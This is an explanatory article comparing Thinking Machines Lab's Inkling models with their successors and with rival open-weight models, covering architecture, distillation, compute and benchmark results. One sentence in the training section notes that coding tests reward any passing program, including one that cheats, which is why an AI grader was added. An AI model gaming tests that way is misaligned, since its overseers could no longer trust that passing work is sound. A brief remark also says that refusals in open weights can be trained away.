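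Inkling-Small also does this work with much less computation than Inkling. On AA-Briefcase, it generates about 29,000 tokens per task, compared with 52,200 for Inkling. Assuming two operations per active parameter for each token, Inkling-Small uses 0.7 quadrillion operations per task and Inkling uses 4.3 quadrillion, about six times as many. On GDPval-AA v2, Inkling uses about four times as many.

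### What two more weeks of training changed

The preview and the final model offer the cleanest comparison in the table because they share the same size and pretraining. Thinking Machines continued reinforcement learning on coding tasks for two weeks, starting from the preview.

The Terminal-Bench score rose by 12 points, and the SimpleQA Verified score fell by 0.3. More practice at coding made the model much better at command-line work but added no facts, as expected, since practice can't supply a date or a name the model never stored. Part of the Terminal-Bench gain could come from the test setup, because the final model card reports results with the best harness and the preview may have used a different one.

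The Audio MC score rose by 5.3 points, although the company describes the extra training only as agentic coding. Both kinds of task require a model to keep track of instructions over many steps, so some of the skill may carry over. The gain may also be partly due to chance, since it is not much larger than the margin of error Scale AI gives for its own results on this test.

### Learning from a larger teacher

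Inkling-Small's results don't show that a developer could have skipped the larger model. Thinking Machines trained the preview partly by on-policy distillation, with Inkling as the teacher. In this method, the smaller model writes its own answers and the larger one evaluates every token. The penalty for a token is usually

log (p_student / p_teacher)

where the two values are the probabilities that each model gives to that token. If the student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the penalty is 2.3. If both gave it 0.5, the penalty is zero. Averaged over the student's answers, the penalty is lowest when the two models agree.

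In distillation, a larger teacher model gives feedback on every token instead of one reward for a whole attempt, so a small model can learn the teacher's way of working through a problem with a fraction of the compute needed to discover it. Some of Inkling-Small's reasoning ability therefore depends on the 975-billion-parameter model that came first. The company hasn't disclosed how much of the post-training used distillation.

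Distillation may also have done little for factual recall. The teacher evaluates only what the student writes, so a fact the student never produces gets no direct feedback. Even when the teacher corrects a fact, the student needs spare parameters to store the correction.

### Why the comparison can't separate the causes

Thinking Machines began training Inkling-Small later, with a different mix of pretraining data and a different training recipe. The company hasn't described either change or said how many tokens the smaller model was trained on. The two models differ in size, data, recipe and post-training, so at least two explanations fit the reasoning scores. The smaller size may have lowered the scores by several points, with better data and training making up the difference. Or size may have made little difference at this scale, in which case the new recipe also added little.

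Whichever explanation is right, better data and training could make up for a 3.5-fold reduction in size on most reasoning tests, which is the useful result for a developer with a fixed budget.

The loss of factual recall also has more than one possible cause. On SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions, Inkling-Small gets fewer than half as many right as Inkling. A model with fewer parameters has less room to store rarely mentioned facts. But a new data mix with more code and mathematics would contain fewer pages about people, places and events, which could lower the score at any size. Size is not the only factor, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scores 34.1% in the same table.

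To separate the causes, the company would have to train both sizes with both recipes. Of the missing models, a small one trained on Inkling's original data with its original recipe would take the least compute, about 29% of what Inkling's pretraining used. Comparing it with Inkling would isolate the effect of size, and comparing it with Inkling-Small would isolate the effect of the training changes.

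The knowledge gap matters less when a model can search. On the web search test BrowseComp, Inkling-Small scores 77.4% and Inkling 77.1%. A customer whose application can't search has a better reason to pay for the larger model.

### A test that holds the weights fixed

Inkling-Small has fewer stored parameters and does less arithmetic per token, and either difference could explain its weaker recall. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an experiment that changes only the amount of arithmetic per token.

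Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November, is a model for laptops with 26.4 billion parameters. Its 24 layers form four blocks of six, and the two middle blocks run three times for every token (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*). Each token therefore makes 48 layer passes, although the model stores only 24 layers.

For research, the company also released a version in which the number of repetitions can vary. Adding passes gave these results:

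- Scores on long-context tests improved.
- The length of task that the model could do without writing out its reasoning, measured in the time a person would need, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three.
- Scores on SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and two tests of visual knowledge did not improve.

The company concludes that knowledge is "mostly a function of total parameter count". The experiment directly supports only the narrower claim that repeating the same weights improves reasoning but adds no facts. This makes it less likely that Inkling-Small's weaker recall comes from doing less arithmetic per token. It doesn't rule out an effect of the data mix, which the experiment did not vary. Inkling's extra arithmetic also differs from repeating layers because it uses more active parameters, which may themselves hold facts.

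Inkling 2 Mini also depended on a larger model. Constantin reports that during training, the company removed two thirds of Mini's experts and then retrained it on 1 trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model.

### What Inkling 2 Small kept and dropped

Inkling 2 Small has more than twice as many parameters as Inkling-Small. The most detailed comparison is PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum based on the model card and the company's public code.

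| | Inkling | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 975 billion | 276 billion | 594 billion |
| Active parameters | 41 billion | 12 billion | 17 billion |
| Active share | 4.2% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Layers | 66 | 42 | 48 |
| Experts per token | 6 of 256, plus 2 shared | 6 of 256, plus 2 shared | 8 of 384 |
| Inputs | Text, images, audio | Text, images, audio | Text, images |
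| Image component | Four-layer hMLP | Four-layer hMLP | Vision encoder with 292 million parameters |

The new model keeps the mixture of local and global attention and the million-token window. It is sparser, and PyTorchKR lists no shared experts for it. If it has none, it also lacks the shared-expert sink, which vLLM and LMSYS presented as new only four months earlier. The comparison has no entry for the short convolutions or the position bias.

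The company also replaced the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, without mentioning it in the announcement or the model card. PyTorchKR found that the new tokenizer uses about 31% more tokens than Inkling-Small's for the same Korean text, so a lower price per token doesn't always mean a cheaper request.

The change in image input matters most for judging Inkling's design. After training two models without encoders, Thinking Machines went back to an encoder, based on Perception Encoder, a 2025 vision network. It processes 20×20-pixel patches and merges them in groups of four. Each resulting vector covers 40×40 pixels, as before, so an image should still take about the same number of tokens.

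The company hasn't explained the change. An encoder may have given better results for the same training compute, which would fit the suspicion of Harwath and colleagues that encoder-free models spend part of their training relearning what an encoder provides. The encoder-free design may also have lost its purpose when the company dropped sound, since it had given sound and images similar paths into the model and matched the interaction models. The reversal is some evidence against encoder-free image input, but it shows nothing about dMel, because Inkling 2 Small has no audio component. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) lists only text and images as inputs for Inkling 2 Mini too, so customers who need sound still have to use Inkling or Inkling-Small.

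### Changes in training and the release of the weights

Thinking Machines Lab credits Inkling 2 Small's gains to more efficient pretraining and one large, unified run of reinforcement learning. The run included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. In many of them, tests checked whether the code worked and an AI grader judged how the model had approached the problem. Tests alone reward any program that passes, including one that cheats or is impossible to maintain, so such a grader can discourage bad habits that the tests miss. According to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company used a context of 256,000 tokens for the run, a quarter of the model's window.

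Thinking Machines also trained the model in NVFP4, the 4-bit format it had used for Inkling's compressed version. The lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explains that this is difficult because every rounded number introduces a small error, and the errors accumulate across layers and training steps. Because the model learns with the rounding in place, operators don't lose accuracy by compressing it to 4 bits afterwards.

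At first, customers could use Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker, where Thinking Machines can monitor use and withdraw access. The company promised to release the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. The weights have since appeared, and RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*, last updated on 24 November, lists an official 4-bit version of about 393 GB under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also lists 13 speed measurements on home hardware, of which the fastest is 31.6 tokens per second on an Apple M3 Ultra.

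### Why 31 can be better than 41

In July, Inkling scored 41 and Inkling-Small scored 40 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, in which Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one number. In November, Thinking Machines announced a score of 31 for Inkling 2 Small and wrote that this score "far surpasses" those of the company's earlier models. The July scores and the company's claim can both be correct only if the index's scale changed in between.

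Harder tests lower every model's score on such an index. Suppose a model scores 90, 40 and 20 on three tests, for an average of 50. If the index replaces the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 15, the average falls to 25, although the model hasn't changed.

Inkling 2 Small's exact score on the newer scale is 30.6. The company's statement implies that Inkling scores well below that but doesn't give its score, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Subtracting 31 from 41 is meaningless because the two scores are on different scales.

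Individual tests can mislead in the same way. Inkling 2 Small scores 13.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Inkling scores 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but these are different versions of the test. On SWE-Bench Verified, which allows a more direct comparison, Inkling 2 Small scores 82.2%, Inkling-Small 80.2% and Inkling 77.6%. Inkling 2 Small therefore repairs software at least as well as Inkling with about 41% as many active parameters. The test is a poor measure of how much better it is, because all three models solve more than three quarters of the tasks.

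## How Inkling compares with other large open-weight models

At its release, Inkling was a strong open-weight model but not the strongest. Thinking Machines Lab compared it with five others on 15 tests of text, coding and agent work. Inkling came second or third on nine of the tests, but first on none. Its pretraining used more compute than that of at least one of the models that beat it. By December 2026, newer open models were far ahead of it.

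### Size and pretraining compute

The table compares Inkling with four of those rivals and with Trinity Large, which the American start-up Arcee AI began releasing in January 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). The compute estimates again assume six operations per active parameter per token. A dash marks a figure missing from the table, though the developer may have published it.

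| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Pretraining tokens | Estimated compute | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% | 45 trillion | 1.11 × 10²⁵ | Text, images, audio |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 0.97 × 10²⁵ | Text |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | – | – | Text, images |
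| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | – | – | Text |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10.0% | – | – | Text |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% | 17 trillion | 0.13 × 10²⁵ | Text |

Inkling's estimated training compute is about 14% higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro's and more than eight times Trinity Large's. GLM-5.2 would have needed about 46 trillion training tokens to match Inkling's compute, and Kimi K2.5 about 58 trillion. Both probably used less compute than Inkling, since even DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

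Inkling is the only model in the table that accepts audio input. Few open models of this size do, and this is its clearest advantage over the others in the table.

### The same arithmetic as GLM-5.2, with more memory

Inkling and GLM-5.2 use almost the same number of parameters per token, but Inkling has 231 billion more in total. *GLM-5* (2026), the developer's report on an earlier version of GLM-5.2 with the same total and per-token parameter counts, helps explain the difference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the corresponding details for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

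| | Inkling | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 66 | 78 | 61 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 6,144 | 6,144 | 7,168 |
| Experts per token | 6 of 256, plus 2 shared | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | 6 of 384, plus 1 shared |
| Inner width of an expert | 3,072 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Attention | Local and global, grouped-query | Compressed and sparse | Compressed, sparse in about half the layers |
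| Position method | Learned bias | – | RoPE on part of each vector |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | – | 1 million tokens |

GLM-5's experts are narrower than Inkling's, with 37.7 million parameters each compared with 56.6 million. GLM-5 has more expert layers (75 against 64), but its experts total 728 billion parameters, 207 billion fewer than Inkling's. The two models do nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token, because GLM-5 has more layers and uses nine experts per token, while Inkling uses eight.

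GLM-5's parameter count leaves out the embeddings, and Inkling's weight files contain 952 billion parameters, not 975 billion. Counted the same way, Inkling has about 206 billion more parameters than GLM-5, nearly all of them in the experts.

An operator therefore needs roughly a quarter more memory for Inkling's weights than for GLM-5.2's. The extra parameters may help Inkling store facts. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests factual recall, scores mostly rise with total size: 32.4% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 38.1% for GLM-5.2, 43.9% for Inkling and 57.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Size isn't the only influence, though, since Kimi K2.5 scores 36.9% with a trillion parameters.

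### Three ways to make long contexts affordable

Most of Inkling's layers attend only to nearby tokens, but its 11 global layers still keep a separate key for every earlier token. DeepSeek's models and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 instead compress the keys and values they store.

GLM-5 compresses each token's keys and values into a shared vector of 512 numbers per layer. Its attention is "sparse" because the attention heads use only the earlier tokens that a small extra component, the indexer, selects as likely to be relevant. At 16-bit precision, the compressed vectors take up about 80 kilobytes per token across all 78 layers, compared with about 45 kilobytes for Inkling's global layers. Inkling's cache is smaller because 55 of its layers store almost nothing, but GLM-5 needs fewer comparisons for each new token in the layers that can access the whole text.

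DeepSeek V4 Pro goes much further by merging neighbouring tokens. It alternates between two kinds of layer:

- In the first kind, the model stores one entry for every four tokens, and an indexer picks the 1,024 most relevant entries for each query.
- In the second kind, the model stores one entry for every 128 tokens and attends to all of them. A million-token text has only about 8,200 such entries.

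Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens without compression, so the model doesn't lose detail in the text just before the current token.

DeepSeek estimates that this cuts the KV cache at a million tokens to about 2% of that of a common baseline that has 8 key-value heads in every layer. With 61 layers, the baseline's cache would be 262 GB, so the reduced cache would be about 5.2 GB. Inkling's is 47.5 GB, or about 24 GB in 8-bit form. The same amount of free server memory could therefore hold several times as many full-length conversations with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with Inkling.

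The drawback is that each merged entry represents several tokens, and the indexer can miss the right entry. Inkling's global layers keep every token separate, which should make it easier to retrieve an exact number or name. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two models on this point. Unlike Thinking Machines, DeepSeek has disclosed how it trained its model for long texts. It began with sequences of 4,000 tokens and extended them to 16,000, 64,000 and finally one million.

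NVIDIA chose a third approach for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), mixing attention layers with Mamba layers, whose memory does not grow with the length of the text. A smaller model in the family, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), has no position encoding. Inkling's global layers are similar for text more than 1,024 tokens away, where their position bias ends.

Open models have since moved further towards compressing the KV cache. DeepSeek's September report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model that uses a newer form of compressed sparse attention in all but the first two layers of its encoder and decoder stack.

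### Text, coding and agent results

The next table gives the scores that Thinking Machines Lab published when it released Inkling. Scores are percentages, except for GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience, and the best open-model score in each row is in bold.

| Test | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7 | **40.1** | 35.9 | 35.9 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
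| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 46.0 | **54.7** | 48.2 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.1 | **99.2** | 96.7 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | **91.1** | 87.9 | 86.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 77.6 | 80.0 | **80.6** | 80.2 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder repairs) | 54.3 | **62.1** | 55.4 | 58.6 | 50.7 | 46.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 63.8 | **82.7** | 64.0 | 71.3 | 51.3 | 56.4 |
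| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 1,238 | **1,514** | 1,307 | 1,190 | 1,009 | 1,164 |
| MCP Atlas (use of outside tools) | 74.1 | **77.8** | 73.2 | 68.1 | 64.0 | 44.7 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 23.7 | **26.8** | 25.8 | 20.6 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 77.1 | – | **83.4** | 83.2 | 74.9 | – |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 43.9 | 38.1 | **57.0** | 38.7 | 36.9 | 32.4 |
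| AA-Omniscience (facts, minus errors) | 2.1 | 4.0 | −10.0 | **6.0** | −8.0 | −1.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8 | 73.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 70.2 | **81.4** |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (questions in many languages) | 88.7 | 89.2 | **89.3** | 88.4 | 84.0 | 85.6 |

GLM-5.2 is the strongest of the six. It beats Inkling on 12 of the 14 tests for which both have scores. Its largest leads are on Terminal-Bench (18.9 percentage points), Humanity's Last Exam without tools (10.4) and with tools (8.7), and SWE-Bench Pro (7.8). Inkling leads only on IFBench, by 6.5 points, and SimpleQA Verified, by 5.8.

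The 276-point gap on GDPval-AA is also large. The test ranks models by comparing their work in pairs. If its points follow the usual Elo formula, a model that is d points ahead wins a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 276 points this gives 83%, so a judge would prefer Inkling's work to GLM-5.2's about one time in six.

DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Inkling on 11 of the 15 tests, though often narrowly. The two are nearly level on Terminal-Bench, at 64.0% and 63.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro recalls far more facts than any of the other five models on SimpleQA Verified, but it has the lowest score on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points for wrong answers. It apparently guesses when it lacks the answer. Inkling is more consistent across these two tests, ranking second on one and third on the other, which fits its training to admit uncertainty.

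Inkling is slightly behind Kimi K2.6, ahead on seven tests and behind on eight. It clearly beats Kimi K2.5, leading on 13 of 15 tests, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, leading on 13 of 14.

### Following instructions, forecasting and refusals

Inkling does best on tests that depend less on long technical work. It scores higher on IFBench than the three closed models in the Thinking Machines Lab model card: Gemini 3.1 Pro (77.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol (72.7%) and Claude Fable 5 (63.5%). Claude Fable 5 is far stronger on most other tests, so a high IFBench score is weak evidence of general ability.

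Forecasting is another strength. On ForecastBench without web search, the version of Inkling that the company tested scored 61.1, compared with 58.1 for Kimi K2.6, 59.1 for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Grok 4.3, the best of the six models. Each score has a margin of error between 0.4 and 1 point, so Inkling is roughly level with Grok 4.3 and clearly ahead of Kimi K2.6, the only other open model. When the models could all search the web, Inkling scored slightly below GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

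Inkling scored 78.0% on the harmful requests in FORTRESS, a safety test about weapons and violence. This was the highest score among the open-weight models, ahead of Nemotron 3 Ultra at 77.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 36.0%. A model could score well by refusing everything, so FORTRESS also includes harmless requests that look similar. Inkling scored 95.9% on these, fourth among the six models compared. Refusals offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can try to train them away.

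### How far the scores are comparable

The scores in the table come from several testers. Artificial Analysis, an outside organisation, tested every model on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking and AA-Omniscience, which makes these the fairest comparisons. Inkling trails GLM-5.2 on all five, so GLM-5.2's overall lead doesn't depend on who ran the tests.

The coding scores are less reliable because the models may have been tested with different harnesses. A harness is the software that determines which tools a model has, how it receives their output and what happens when the conversation gets too long. On SWE-Bench Verified, Inkling used a plain command line, while the other models' scores come from their own developers. On Terminal-Bench, Thinking Machines ran Inkling in an internal harness and used other developers' scores for their models where it could find them.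 Developers can choose the harness that suits their model best, so differences in self-reported scores may partly reflect differences in harness.

Scoring rules can also differ between developers. Thinking Machines gave zero to the few Terminal-Bench solutions that Inkling found through web search. If another developer was less strict, its model would have a small advantage.

Raschka warns that small gaps between results from such different setups are hard to interpret. Inkling trails GLM-5.2 on SWE-Bench Verified by 2.4 points, or 12 of 500 tasks, which a different harness could easily reverse. The 18.9-point gap on Terminal-Bench is harder to attribute to the setup. A better harness might narrow it, but GLM-5.2 also leads on GDPval-AA's professional tasks, where the same tester evaluated both models.

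Inkling beats GLM-5.2 on two tests, neither of which Thinking Machines took from Artificial Analysis. Its leads are large enough to take seriously, but an outside test under equal conditions would be better evidence.

Thinking Machines chose the 15 tests, and a different selection could also move Inkling up or down a place. Because a developer has no reason to pick tests that make its own model look bad, the company's table is unlikely to understate Inkling's position by much.

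### Why more compute didn't produce a better model

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best model for examining this question because DeepSeek published the model's training token count. By the simple estimate, V4 Pro used slightly less pretraining compute than Inkling, but it scored higher on most tests.

Some explanations for the gap are unlikely because the two models have so much in common. Both largely follow DeepSeek-V3 in how they use experts, including the load-balancing bias, though only Inkling keeps DeepSeek-V3's sigmoid router. Both developers also trained most of the weights with Muon, so the choice of optimiser can't explain much of the gap. Zhipu AI also used Muon for GLM-5.

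Inkling was trained on about 1,100 tokens per active parameter and DeepSeek V4 Pro on about 670, so DeepSeek put a larger share of its compute into model size and a smaller share into data. DeepSeek V4 Pro also has about 1.7 times as many total parameters as Inkling, which probably accounts for much of its advantage in factual recall. Size doesn't explain why GLM-5.2 is stronger than Inkling on most tests, because GLM-5.2 is the smaller model.

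Inkling's 45 trillion training tokens include text, images, audio and video, whereas DeepSeek describes its data as web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. Inkling used less compute on text than DeepSeek V4 Pro did, unless text made up more than about 88% of Inkling's tokens. Thinking Machines has not disclosed text's share, which could be anywhere from 22% to 94%, so Inkling may have had much less text training than its total suggests.

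Breadth, the company's stated aim, doesn't fully distinguish Inkling from other models. Kimi K2.6 also accepts images and outscores Inkling on most of the harder reasoning and coding tests. Inkling-Small accepts the same types of input as Inkling and does about as well on reasoning with far fewer parameters.

Inkling-Small provides the best evidence about Inkling's pretraining data and recipe. It gained from better data and a better recipe, which implies that Inkling's could have been improved, although Inkling-Small also learned directly from Inkling.

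Differences in design, data and training methods between two developers could easily outweigh a 14% difference in compute. DeepSeek compared its own models under identical conditions before post-training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, beat the older DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion total and 37 billion active, on most tests. DeepSeek credits the newer model's design, data and training methods.

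**Post-training.** GLM-5.2's lead over Inkling is widest on the command-line test, which measures a skill that models learn largely in post-training. The lead is much narrower on science and general knowledge questions. Inkling's reasoning scores were still rising when Thinking Machines stopped its reinforcement learning, so more training would probably have helped. Two extra weeks of reinforcement learning raised Inkling-Small's Terminal-Bench score by 12 points.

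DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them through on-policy distillation, the method Thinking Machines later used for Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines instead trained Inkling on all subjects in one reinforcement learning programme. Specialist models might perform better in each subject, but no published experiment compares the two approaches on models like these.

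Thinking Machines called Inkling its "first major training effort". Inexperience could weaken a model only through its data, settings or post-training, but it makes weaknesses in all three more likely. DeepSeek's report, for example, describes sudden jumps in the training penalty, which its engineers traced to extreme values in the expert layers. The router seemed to make these values worse. The engineers found that it helped to choose experts using slightly older weights and to limit the size of some values inside the experts. A team training its first large model has to discover such problems for itself. Thinking Machines has not said whether it had similar problems.

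The evidence is strongest for data and post-training, because the company improved both within months and saw better results. Breadth probably weakened Inkling's text performance, but nobody outside the company can estimate by how much.

### Overtaken within two days

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, two days after Inkling's release, according to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). Demand was so high that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days later. It planned to release the weights by 27 July. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which is nearly three times Inkling's.

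At launch, Artificial Analysis ranked Inkling as the best American open model, though it never led open models as a whole. It lost that position by November. On 5 November, Artificial Analysis wrote that Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released.

### Inkling's standing in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and Amazon's Ergo first among American open-weight models. The ranking uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

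| Model | Progress Index | Time since a closed model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 177 days |

Raschka measured the delay from the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. The delay was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured from Claude Fable 5.1, and 177 days for Ergo, measured from Claude Fable 5. The best Chinese and American open models are therefore about three months apart. Closed laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with unreleased models.

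According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with additional post-training and about 3 trillion parameters. Its gains were largest on tasks that require repeated coding, tool use and debugging, the areas in which Inkling was furthest behind GLM-5.2 in July. Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, is much closer to Inkling in size, with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active.

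Raschka's comparison doesn't include Inkling, but the Intelligence Index, the other combined score from Artificial Analysis, gives a rough position. Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on the current version, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, which puts Inkling-Small at about 13. Inkling was only one point ahead of it on the July version, so if the two are still close, Inkling is also in the low teens. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 46 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58 to the closed Claude Opus 5.5. Even the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B scores 20.

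The estimate is uncertain because the current index has a different mix of tests. Factual accuracy makes up 10% of the index and favours Inkling over Inkling-Small, but another 15% comes from AA-Briefcase, a test of office work on which Inkling-Small did better.

Direct results for Inkling on two newer tests are consistent with this. In AA-3D, models build interactive 3D scenes, and in Code2Video-AA, they make videos with code. Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 583 points on AA-3D and 467 on Code2Video-AA, compared with 966 and 899 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. By the Elo formula, judges would prefer the Google model's work about nine times in ten on both tests.

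The change of index also raises the question of whether the July results overstated the abilities of open models. In the new version, 60% of the index comes from tests whose questions or answers are private, and the gap between the best closed and best open models widened from 3 points to 12 when it was introduced. Some open models may have done well on the older tests partly because their training data contained similar questions or the answers themselves. The new tests are also harder and cover different skills, which could also explain the wider gap. Most of the tests in Inkling's table are public, so its scores, like those of its rivals, may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar work.
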